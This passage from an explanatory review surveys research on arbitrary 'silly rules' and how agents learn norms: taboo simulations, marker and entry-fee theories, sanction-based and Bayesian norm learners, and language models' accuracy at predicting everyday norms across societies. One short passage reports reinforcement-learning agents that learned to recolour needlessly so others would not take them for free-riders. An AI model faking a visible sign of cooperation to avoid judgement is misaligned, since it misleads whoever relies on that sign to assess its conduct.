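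Differences among populations in the same condition give some support to the practice explanation. The researchers trained 15 populations with each set of taboos. Where only the poison was taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The solo tests showed a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.86 without the silly rule and −0.46 with it. Köster and colleagues point out that all the populations with the silly rule punished a lot and were rarely poisoned, which leaves less variation to correlate.

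### How far the berry study reaches

The silly rule raised total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stretches and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After they corrected for making ten comparisons, only the fourth and fifth remained significant. Populations with only the poison taboo caught up later.

A temporary gain matters more if a group often has to learn enforcement from scratch. In the simulation, all the agents start as novices at the same time. A child or a new care-home resident usually joins people who already know how to object when someone breaks a rule, and who would do so competently even if the group had no silly rules. Silly rules might then improve only the newcomer's own skill at enforcing.

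The study also rewards agents for hitting a marked agent, by nearly as much as for eating four berries. The usual puzzle about third-party punishment is why anyone would punish when it leaves them worse off, and Köster and colleagues accept that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. They compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare acts unlawful and ordinary citizens were free to take an outlaw's property. In most communities, people gain nothing material by objecting to a violation. Köster and colleagues suggest that people might instead punish because others punish those who fail to do so. They expect that their agents would learn this too if failing to punish also left a mark, but they did not test it.

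The way the simulation marks offenders probably matters more for the practice explanation. Every offender turns the same colour, whichever taboo it broke, so an agent that has learned to punish one offence can punish the other without recognising what the offender did. In a care home, people have to notice slippers in one case and a missing packet of biscuits in the other, and the tactful words that work for slippers may not work for theft. Some skill would carry over, such as the nerve to speak up, but surely less than in the simulation.

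Besides giving agents more practice, the silly rule exposes them to more punishments, which might in itself make them more cautious about berries. Marking some agents at random would help to separate these effects, because the others would get practice without learning to link the extra punishments to any berry.

Evidence from people is mixed. The small shifts that Désilets and colleagues measured in Quebec support the idea that enforcement generalises to new breaches, although the participants learned which reaction to choose, not how to carry it out. Heyes describes children learning in the opposite order, with early enforcement building on early compliance. On this view, a child used to the normal way of doing things feels uncomfortable when somebody departs from it, and so is less friendly to that person. The two orders are compatible if the child grows up among adults who already enforce,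 because somebody has to enforce before others learn to comply, but that need not be the learner. Heyes's account does suggest, though, that a child's enforcement may depend less on practised skill than the simulation assumes.

No direct replication of either silly-rule study seems to have appeared. The closest extension, *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), has no silly rule. Sixteen agents planted and ate berries of three colours, which ripened fastest if everyone planted the same colour. Planting brought no reward, so agents had an incentive to leave it to others. In the two versions with a rule, agents were rewarded for punishing anyone who did not plant red. In one, they could also read the approved colour off an "altar" in the middle of the map; in the other, the rule was hidden. Leaving out what agents gained and lost by punishing, groups with an altar collected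 the most reward, followed by groups with the hidden rule, then groups that could punish but had no rule. According to *Altared Environments*, agents with the altar kept punishing those who stopped planting, whereas agents with the hidden rule largely gave up punishing. This suggests that enforcement lasts better when agents can look up the rule, but it doesn't show whether agents would punish without being rewarded for it, which Köster and colleagues also left open.

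### Markers, entry fees and hidden uses

Other researchers explain pointless rules without reference to enforcement. McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, start from the fact that people do better when they deal with others who share their norms. In their model, as the Computational Model Library describes it, people cannot see a stranger's norms before interacting, but they can see a marker such as dress.

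Suppose that equal numbers of traders from two villages meet at a market. One village pays on the spot and the other pays at the next market, so a deal between the two ends in a quarrel. A trader who picks partners at random will find one with the same payment habit half the time. Now suppose that each village has its own arbitrary style of hat, which 80% of its people wear, while the rest wear the other village's hat. A trader who picks partners wearing her own village's hat will find one with the same payment habit 80% of the time. People who wear the usual hat for their village then trade more successfully, others copy them, and the link between hats and payment habits gets stronger.

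This is a good explanation for why so many pointless rules concern dress and speech, which strangers notice first. It also fits the Awá, who treat the odd man's arrows as a sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness". It fits less well for rules that outsiders never see, or that apply only to some members of a group, such as food taboos for pregnant women.

A burdensome rule could also help a group by keeping out people who wouldn't contribute. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict rules about food and clothing do this for religious groups, by deterring people who would take the benefits of membership and give nothing back. This works only if people who follow pointless rules are also more cooperative. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2012), in *Rules, Rule-Following, and Cooperation*, tested this with a series of five red traffic lights, similar to the single light that Gächter and colleagues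 used later. Waiting at all five cost a participant about 2 euros out of a possible 6. Without telling participants, the researchers then sorted each batch of eight into two groups, the four who had waited longest and the other four.

Each group played ten rounds of a game in which members could put money into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Both kinds of group began by contributing just under 60% of their money. By the last round, the groups of rule-followers contributed 64% and the groups of rule-breakers 29%. Groups that the researchers had not sorted ended at 42%, and in those groups rule-followers contributed no more than rule-breakers. Rule-followers seem to cooperate as long as others do, so grouping them together helps keep contributions high.

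The participants did not know that anyone would use their patience at the traffic lights to choose their partners. If they had known, free riders might have waited too, and real religious groups and clubs face this problem. The experiment is also the best evidence here for the information model's assumption that how people treat pointless rules reveals how they will behave when something is at stake. But the experiment concerns following rules, and the model needs the assumption to hold for punishing those who break them. Cubitt and Gaechter, in *Rule Following and Cooperation*, have registered an online experiment with 520 participants on how rule-following relates to cooperation, and a follow-up that compares people's expectations about pointless and useful rules.

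Finally, a rule may look silly only because nobody can see what it is for. Köster and colleagues mention that many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health, though the people who do it often do not know why it works. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* cites research in Fiji showing that taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women selectively ruled out the most toxic sea creatures. Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish during pregnancy because they fear that the spirits that protect water animals will make them ill. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that the taboo may be related to the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in such fish. Pesticides are recent, however, so they might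 explain why an old taboo is useful now but not how it began.

People can easily find a use for almost any taboo after the fact, and some taboos seem to have none. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs* reports that pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape avoid foods including fish, potatoes and peaches, but no research has established that these foods cause the harm people fear. Other taboos benefit some members at the expense of the rest. Meyer-Rochow (2009), in *Food taboos*, describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who forbid women fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruits, and interprets such rules as a tendency for part of a society to reserve certain foods for itself. A rule that leaves more meat for the men is important by the 2018 definition because it materially benefits someone other than the women who follow it, though it hardly benefits the group.

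Even the rule about shoes at lunch could have a hidden use, because loose slippers make people more likely to fall. The explanations can all be true of the same rule, but different evidence would count against each one.

| Explanation | What the shoe rule would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Let residents see whether others still enforce rules | People who object to slippers ignore theft |
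| Practice | Give residents occasions to learn how to object | Residents were already good at objecting before the rule existed |
| Group marker | Let strangers guess which other norms the wearer follows | Nobody from outside ever sees the dining room |
| Entry fee | Put off people who would exploit the others | Free riders wear shoes as readily as anyone else |
| Hidden use | Prevent falls | Residents in slippers fall no more often than the rest |

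None of this would show where the rule came from. Köster and colleagues say that the higher rewards in their simulation with silly rules are not evidence that human societies developed such rules for that reason.

### What a machine should do about silly rules

Wynn and colleagues tested language models on 48 silly rules, including one that replaces "because" with "brimble". Li and colleagues also invented arbitrary norms for their test. A machine that works among people has a harder task because it faces a mix of silly and important rules.

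Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes a machine could make if it ignored the difference between pointless rules and important ones. First, it could expect all rules to vary equally from place to place. Dress codes can differ for any reason or none, whereas rules such as speed limits usually differ only when circumstances do. A care robot that moves to another home should therefore relearn what people wear to lunch, but it can be fairly sure that taking their biscuits is still wrong. Second, the machine could treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important, which matters only when it cannot follow them all. If a resident in slippers feels faint and needs to sit down in the dining room, the robot should not send her back for her shoes.

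They also ask what happens to people if machines do not help to enforce silly rules. They leave this open, but their model suggests an answer. Suppose that 60% of residents are punishers and that a robot that never objects is the bystander in one interaction in five. Residents who count the robot as another resident will find that only 48% of bystanders punish, and they may take their biscuits back to their rooms even though the residents are as willing to punish as before. If they learn not to count the robot, their estimate will be right again, but they will learn nothing from a fifth of their encounters. Programming the robot to object to slippers would not solve this, because its objections would show how it was programmed, not whether the residents would stand up to a thief.

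The robot would also need to know which rules are silly, and it could not learn this from sanctions alone. In the berry world, agents received the same punishment for eating the harmless berry as for eating the poisonous one. A robot that had seen residents scold each other over slippers, but had never seen anyone fall, might conclude that the shoe rule was silly and bring a resident her slippers when she asked for them.

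## Agents that infer the rules from sanctions or from conduct

In the berry simulation, Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and made every offender change colour. An agent that joins a real community has to work out which acts count as offences, a problem computer scientists call norm detection. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes a visiting agent that moves freely between communities, knows nothing of their norms, and needs an algorithm to identify them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several of the many algorithms proposed since then, including statistical tests of which rules best explain behaviour, methods that infer agents' plans from their actions, and data mining for prohibitions.

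An agent can infer a group's norms from how members respond to an act or from whether they commit it themselves.

### Learning from who gets punished

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, consider agents that share a world but not their programs or rewards, such as self-driving cars from rival companies. These agents can still share a record of who punished whom. Human drivers could add to the record by honking, and a car that moved to another city could learn the local driving customs from that city's record.

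The agents play a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act at each step, their actions help determine what happens next, and each collects its own reward. An agent can punish another by firing a beam at it, and has a chance to do so whenever another agent is within range. Whether or not it fires, every agent in the game receives a copy of what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, labeled with whether it punished. If a care home worked this way, each time a robot crossed in front of the television, every robot in the building would receive a picture of the scene and a note of whether a resident complained.

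This scheme treats letting an act pass as approval. That is crude, because people in the Quebec survey by Désilets and colleagues usually chose to do nothing about a breach. The "punished" label can also mislead, because agents sometimes fire just to get a rival away from a berry, much as drivers honk to warn people as well as to scold them.

Each agent trains its own classifier on these examples. The classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a number Ψ between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the group is to punish what the picture shows. Training reduces an error equal to −log Ψ for an example labelled "punished" and −log(1 − Ψ) for one labelled "let pass". For a scene that led to punishment, the error is about 0.1 if the network outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1.

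Punishments are rare, so each training batch combines 32 of them with 1,024 occasions that passed without one, and gives the two sets equal total weight. A well-trained classifier therefore outputs more than 0.5 for anything the group punishes more often than average, even if the group usually lets it pass. Suppose a robot crosses in front of the television 100 times and draws ten complaints, then goes round behind the chairs 100 times and draws one. The classifier would give crossing a score of 0.66 and going round a score of 0.15. This weighting helps in a community where people seldom complain, but in a group with no norms, a small difference in how often agents happen to get hit can look like disapproval.

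A punishment in this game also gives information to every agent that receives the record of it. Leibo and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning, which treats a punishment as a number that the target receives, has trouble explaining how people learn from seeing someone else punished.

An agent that can predict what the group punishes still has no reason to punish anyone itself, so Vinitsky and colleagues build one in. An agent that hits another gets a bonus, α, if its own classifier gives the scene a score of at least 0.5, and a penalty, β, if the score is lower. An agent that doesn't hit anyone gets neither. The willingness to punish is therefore an assumption, as it was in the berry simulation. The agents have no built-in motive to obey, and learn to comply only because being hit lowers their reward. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark for up to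 50. A second hit while the mark remains removes the agent from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

### The planting game and the cleaning game

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where everyone gains if most agents do the same unrewarded work. The planting game is much like the one in *Altared Environments*. In it, 16 agents eat and plant red, green and blue berries, and a colour grows back faster the more sites it covers. Berries return three times as fast when all sites are the same colour as when the three colours have equal shares. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half have the same preference for green, and no agent prefers blue. Each agent would rather eat than plant, and would rather others planted its favourite colour.

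In the cleaning game, agents eat apples, which grow faster when the amounts of two kinds of pollution are more unequal. If the agents clean up both kinds equally, no apples grow. In both games, an agent's colour shows the work it last did, and the agent turns grey if it eats without working, so the others can see who is free-riding.

The researchers compared groups that had the classifier and the motive to punish with groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, in 20 runs of the planting game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half the sites on average, and agents in the cleaning game settled on one kind of pollution. Total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting losses from punishment, although these agents punished about as often as the ordinary learners in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game.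 In the planting game, their punishments made free-riding or planting any other colour riskier than planting the dominant one.

They then changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

| Change | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rises steeply at first, then falls quickly |
| Each agent learns only from punishments it witnesses | Better than ordinary learners, worse than with the full record |
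| α and β both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still better than ordinary learners |

The first of these results is the most worrying for a machine that has to keep up with a community. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped the classifier from learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. They suggest two reasons why it deteriorates otherwise. One is that free-riding disappears quickly, and if agents do not cut back on punishing equally fast, they punish cooperative agents by mistake and their classifiers learn to recommend doing so. The other is that a classifier may forget how to treat an offence that nobody commits any more, so the offence returns. A robot that learned only from scoldings would have the same trouble in an orderly care home, where nobody blocks the television, so nobody complains. But if its engineers stopped the classifier from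 learning, the robot would not learn about later changes in what the residents wanted.

The second result is more encouraging, because a real robot would mostly learn from what happens in front of it. But all the agents in these experiments began as novices together, so the results show how a group can form a norm without testing how well a newcomer would learn an existing one.

### How an accident becomes a norm

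At the start of training, agents fire more or less at random or to get at berries. Suppose by chance they have hit 6% of the red planters who came within range and 5% of the blue planters. If the classifiers pick up this difference, agents get a bonus for hitting red planters and a penalty for hitting blue ones. Red planters then get hit more often, the difference becomes clearer, and agents switch to planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

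Some of their groups ended up with mostly blue berries. Compared with an all-red world, an all-blue one gives agents who prefer red half as many points per berry and is no better for those who prefer green. An all-blue world is still better than an even mixture, in which berries grow a third as fast, though an agent that eats whatever it finds averages 1.33 points per berry instead of 1. The agents therefore benefit from agreeing on a color, but nothing in the process leads them to agree on the best one.

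Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that they cannot fully explain why a group arrives at one norm rather than another. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) tries to provide a theory of this. It treats norms as correlated equilibria, as Gintis does, and develops an evolutionary account of them for groups of reinforcement learners.

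In an early version of the planting game, agents also learned to recolour berries rapidly just so that others would not take them for free-riders. Eating a berry could turn an agent grey, and grey agents tended to get hit. The researchers stopped the needless recolouring by letting agents keep their colour for longer once one kind of berry dominated. People who knew that a robot judged them by a visible sign would have a similar reason to fake it.

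### Learning from what people do

Suppose a lawn lies between the care home's back door and the gate. A new robot sees people walk round the lawn and has to infer whether a rule forbids crossing it. Assume that a person going to the gate walks round with probability 0.95 if there is a rule and 0.3 if there is none, perhaps because they like the path. Before watching anyone, the robot puts the chance of a rule at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99.

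By Bayes' rule, each person who goes round multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. After three people, the odds are about 0.32 to 1, which is a probability of 0.24. After five, the probability is 0.76, and after seven it is 0.97. People cross with probability 0.05 under a rule and 0.7 without one, so each crossing divides the odds by 14. If seven people go round and then one crosses, the probability falls to 0.70. The robot can make these updates without seeing anybody scolded.

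Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use this kind of reasoning in what they call a norm-augmented Markov game. They define a norm as a function that sorts any history of an agent's behaviour into compliance or violation. Each agent has a prior probability, for every candidate norm ν, that all the agents follow it nearly all the time. Each agent also has a built-in cost, C, for breaking norms that it believes in. The reward for a step can be written as

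reward = task reward − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · violation(ν)

where the sum runs over the candidate norms, and violation(ν) is 1 if the agent breaks ν and 0 if not. In the formula that Li and colleagues use, the penalty comes from a sanction. Here it comes from the agent's own belief. If taking an apple is worth 1, breaking a norm costs 1, and the agent is 76% sure of a norm against taking it, the apple is worth only 0.24. Weighing every combination of norms in this way would take too much computation, so in most of the experiments with a single learner it simply obeyed any norm that it considered at least 95% likely.

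The robot on the lawn was given the probabilities 0.95 and 0.3, whereas these agents calculate such probabilities by planning. A learner works out how good each move would be for another agent that wanted apples and respected a given norm. It assumes that better moves are more likely, with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. To simplify, suppose an agent can step onto an apple worth 1 or onto an empty patch worth 0. Without a norm, it avoids the apple with probability 0.27. If a norm against taking the apple subtracts 1 from the value of that move, both moves are worth 0, and the agent avoids the apple half the time. Each avoidance the learner sees therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86. Starting from the prior of 0.05 that Oldenburg and Tan used, the learner would need to see ten avoidances to reach 95%.

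### What the conduct learner got right and wrong

The learner joined three experienced agents in a world with apple trees, a river that gradually became polluted, and marked territories. Apples grew back more slowly when few other apples were nearby or when the river was dirty. The experienced agents followed five norms. For example, they did not take apples from another agent's territory, cleaners had to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted, and farmers had to pay cleaners in apples. The learner chose among 68 candidate norms, which the researchers generated by combining features of the world with different numbers. Groups that followed the five norms collected more reward and kept more of their apple fields alive than groups that followed none.

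The learner picked up most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners without a model of the world need millions. But the comparison is uneven, because the Bayesian learner started with a reasonably accurate model of the world, could see everything that happened, and had a list of candidate norms that included the five correct ones. A robot in a care home would have to come up with the candidates itself, and its list would be much longer.

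By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were in force. These averages suggest that it had accepted about four correct norms and nine incorrect ones. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it accepted were wrong. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted only 25% of the norms in force, but 47% of the norms it had accepted were correct.

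Some of the extra norms were harmless. Anyone who cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% polluted also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% polluted, so a learner that accepts both norms behaves no differently. Other errors were more serious. The learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the agents cleaned the river regularly and it hardly ever got that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also underestimated a real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners. Farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay, and often failed, so even after 300 steps the learner put the probability of this norm at only 0.4 on average.

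### Passing norms on without punishment

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan used six agents, two in each role. Three knew the norms at the start. Each agent died at a fixed age, and a novice with the same role took its place. The agents did not punish each other, so the novices could learn only by watching.

The prohibition on overpicking apples passed to new generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because newcomers could watch all five other agents follow it. Obligations attached to a role were passed on much less reliably. A novice cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, and the group sometimes forgot these duties even when agents lived for 600 steps. The problem was made worse by how agents handled uncertainty in this experiment, which was to draw a fresh sample of norms to follow every ten steps. A cleaner on the way to the river might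 drop the duty halfway there, and a novice who was watching would learn nothing from it.

These results show that agents can learn what a norm requires by watching alone. But because every agent was built to dislike breaking norms, the results do not show that a norm would survive without punishment in a group where some members would rather ignore it. Oldenburg and Tan point out that engineers can often build this dislike into machines, but nobody can build it into the residents.

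They also started some groups in which no agent knew any norms. Each agent tried following various candidate norms, the others took this as evidence that those norms existed, and their beliefs converged. Many of the norms the agents settled on were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The silly-rule models in the previous section did not explain where such rules come from. One possible explanation is that agents who assume a shared rule exists can create one by looking for it. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), which extends this approach to medical data, also warns that such agents may learn nonfunctional or even irrational norms.

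### When the lawn is muddy

Now suppose that rain has made the lawn muddy. People walk around it with probability 0.95 to keep their shoes clean, whether or not there is a rule, so seeing them do it is no evidence of a rule. But a robot that ignores the mud will still multiply the odds of a rule by 3.2 for each person who walks around the lawn. After ten people, it will be almost certain that there is a rule, even if there isn't one.

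The robot would do much better if it considered mud as an alternative explanation. The last column of the table is for a robot that can't see the ground and assigns mud a one-in-five chance.

| People who have gone round | Probability of a rule, ignoring mud | Probability of a rule, allowing for mud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

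The probability in the last column never rises above 0.05, however many people go round, because mud explains their behavior as well as a rule does and was more likely to begin with. The robot needs evidence that mud would not explain. If five people went round on the first day and another five on a day when the robot knew the ground was dry, the probability would rise to 0.94.

Oldenburg and Tan's agents could not let one explanation weaken another in this way, because they saved computation by updating the probability of each norm as though it were the only one in force. Oldenburg and Tan blame this shortcut for the overlapping norms their learner accepted. But even a perfect calculation would not have helped the robot if mud was not among the explanations it considered.

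### Telling a rule from a goal or a habit

People might keep off muddy grass because they want clean shoes, even if no rule forbids walking on it. They might also go round it out of habit. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Why people go round | When the lawn dries | When somebody crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: to keep their shoes clean | They start to cross | Nobody minds |
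| Habit | They keep going round | Nobody minds |
| Rule | They keep going round | Somebody may object |

Watching people on a dry day can rule out mud as the reason they don't cross, but a learner usually needs to see a reaction to tell a habit from a rule. Suppose that people shout at 30% of those who cross if there is a rule, and at 1%, for other reasons, if there is none. One shout then multiplies the odds that there is a rule by 30. If the person who crossed was a visitor who would have crossed either way, the full factor of 30 applies. If she was a resident who would know about any rule, her crossing divides the odds by 14, so the crossing and the shout together only about double them. A learner that uses both conduct and reactions as evidence therefore has to know who is a full member of the group.

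A learner that looks only for goals can miss social norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a machine that learns to make arrows from the Awá by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert is trying to maximise. The machine would probably drop the Awá's feather rules, which do not help an arrow fly, and its designers might be satisfied with the result. It might also give a dead man's arrows to somebody else, although the Awá bury a man's arrows with him.

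This is a thought experiment, and a more flexible learner might copy the steps better. It could infer that Awá men simply like the smell of smoke or the look of dark feathers, and then reproduce every step. But it would still have mistaken a rule for a taste. The other men mock one man who prefers bright feathers, which they would have no reason to do if dark feathers were only a matter of taste. A machine that treated the feathers as a preference would not predict the mockery, and might offer bright feathers to any customer who asked for them.

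Even "rule" may be too narrow a word for the men's arrow-making. Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal observed the Awá between 2005 and 2009. In *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010), they conclude that neither function nor symbolism explains the practice, because it is bound up with the men's sense of who they are. The men have kept it up despite the spread of shotguns, while many other crafts have disappeared. If they are right, a man might go on making arrows this way even if the others stopped mocking people who don't, whereas a machine that had classified the practice as an enforced rule would predict that he would stop.

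### Learning what people avoid

Robotics researchers use inverse constraint learning to look for rules directly. The method assumes that the machine already knows the expert's goal and has to find the limits within which the expert pursues it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that a constraint forbids highly rewarding behaviour that the expert still avoided.

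*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as two alternating steps. The machine first trains a simulated agent to reach the goal as well as it can. It then trains a classifier to separate the places where this agent goes from the places where the expert goes. The machine retrains the agent to avoid the places the classifier has marked, and the two steps repeat. On the way to the gate, the simulated agent would cut across the lawn while the residents went round it, so the classifier would mark the lawn as forbidden. It would also do so if the residents were only avoiding mud, unless the engineers had made keeping shoes clean part of the goal.

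The method may also get the boundary wrong by learning the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid breaking a constraint, instead of the constraint itself. For example, a porter whose heavy trolley takes two metres to stop will slow down well before a flower bed. A machine might learn from this that nobody may approach the flower bed at walking speed, but that rule depends partly on the trolley's stopping distance. A light robot that can stop at once would then be slower than it needs to be, and a robot heavier than the trolley might still run into the flower bed.

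Engineers sometimes give a machine norms instead of having it learn them. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained two reinforcement-learning agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Both received the task reward, and one was also rewarded for following three principles: making outcomes predictable, aligning values, and taking account of who has the advantage. That agent did much better than the other, and about as well as a language model that had the same principles in its prompt. This suggests that agents don't pick up such behaviour just by getting good at a task. But somebody had to identify the three principles first, and a robot could not work out from such general principles which armchair to leave empty.

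### Which expectations the agents represent

A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations to model agents. In her terms, a pattern that people follow only because they expect others to follow it, such as a fashion, is a descriptive norm, not a social norm.

By this standard, the agents that Oldenburg and Tan built have only an empirical expectation. They estimate the probability that everyone else follows a norm, and follow it themselves if that probability is high enough. They assume that the others already know the norms for certain, so they don't have to work out what anyone else believes. Every rule is therefore a descriptive norm to them. They would treat the ban on hitting residents like a fashion for cardigans, and would drop either if enough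 people stopped following it.

The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built form expectations about how others will react. These are closer to normative expectations, but they are still predictions of behaviour, because the classifier estimates whether the group would punish an act, not whether anyone thinks it is wrong. An agent also earns reward from the classifier's output only for punishing others. It obeys the rules itself because it has learned to avoid being punished, as did the reinforcement learner that Li and colleagues trained. Hadfield and Weingast could probably accept such an agent as a full member of a group, because it predicts the common classification and helps to enforce it, but Brennan and colleagues could not, because it doesn't disapprove of anything.

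The two types of agent would reach different conclusions about the armchair by the window. The sanction learner would get a long series of examples labelled "let pass" from the afternoon when a new resident sat there and nobody objected, and it would infer that anyone may use the chair. The conduct learner would count the same afternoon as one violation against two years of avoidance, and it would probably leave the chair empty.

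The two learners would also differ over the quiz show that eight of the ten residents are secretly tired of. Nobody changes the channel, so the sanction learner never sees whether doing so is punished. The conduct learner does better if it knows what the residents like to watch. It sees eight people act against their own wishes every evening, takes this as strong evidence of a rule, and correctly predicts that they will do the same tomorrow. But if a nurse then told the residents how many of them are bored, the conduct learner would still expect them to sit through the quiz until it had seen several of them change the channel, because it does not represent what each resident thinks the others want.

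Both designs also treat everyone as a single group. The sanction learner pools all punishments, no matter who delivers them, and the conduct learner assumes one set of norms for all, though some of those norms apply only to certain roles. Neither could therefore learn that the swap of meat for vegetables in the Viennese home was acceptable to the residents but had to be kept from the nurses.

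## What language models already know about familiar norms

The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues and Oldenburg and Tan built started with no knowledge of human customs, but a language model has already learned a great deal about them from text in which people constantly describe, recommend and complain about each other's behaviour. A care robot that ran on a language model might well avoid blocking the television before anyone had shown disapproval. Researchers have mostly measured this knowledge by comparing models' estimates with surveys.

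### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 555 Americans rated everyday acts from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a church, a lift and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 of them. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario.

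Each model's score was its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the real averages across all the scenarios. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, and the real average was 6.43, so its error there was 3.70. Each survey participant got a score in the same way, based on how far their own ratings were from the averages.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error |
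|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The participants could only give whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference. Even then, the weakest model beat 96% of people.

The comparison still favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the residents of a care home rate wearing slippers at lunch 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so every resident is 3 points off, while a model that answers 5 has no error, even though nobody holds that view. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate an act are mostly reporting a standard they believe others share. This is plausible for belching in church, but less so for the eight residents who are secretly tired of the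 quiz show, who would rate changing the channel much higher than they believe the others would.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if an act were simply right or wrong, even when the question was about a population's average.

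One explanation for the models' success is that they summarize many people's opinions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely a model is to accept it. A resident may know the views of a few dozen people well, whereas a model has learned from the writing of millions. This would make models especially good at estimating average opinion.

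### Mistakes that models share

Some of the models' errors were large. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all underestimated how appropriate Americans find reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants thought of hymns and prayers, while the models took it to mean reading alone during the service. All four models also underestimated the appropriateness of mumbling at the cinema, which may sound rude but is about the most considerate way to talk there. They overestimated the appropriateness of kissing at the cinema, possibly because it is so common in fiction. These explanations are guesses, since the researchers could not see the models' training data.

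The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, with correlations between any two models ranging from 0.29 to 0.60 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). There were exceptions, such as GPT-5 being too lenient about reading in church, but a second model is generally a poor check on the first. The follow-up study found that averaging several models' estimates hardly improved accuracy, whereas averaging people's estimates improved it greatly, because different people make different mistakes. Combining people's estimates with models' estimates worked best. An engineer checking a care robot's assumptions would therefore probably learn more from a few residents than from another model.

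### Ninety societies

Knowing what Americans think on average is of limited use to a robot in another country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models against a survey of 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues published in 2025. For each society, the models estimated the average rating of each of 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

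| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey across scenarios, within a society | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the survey across societies, for one scenario | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the real ones | 49% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Respondents with a larger error than the model | 55% | 46% | 82% | 58% |

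The top row shows that the models predicted fairly well which acts people in a given society find better or worse. But this mostly reflects judgments that hold everywhere, such as that shouting at a funeral is worse than talking at a party. The models were much worse at estimating in which societies people mind a given act more. They also underestimated how much societies differ. Where the surveyed societies spanned two points, the models' estimates typically spanned about one.

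GPT-5 beat 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, but across the 90 societies it beat 55% of respondents on average, and in one society only 5%. The two surveys used different scenarios and scales, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large.

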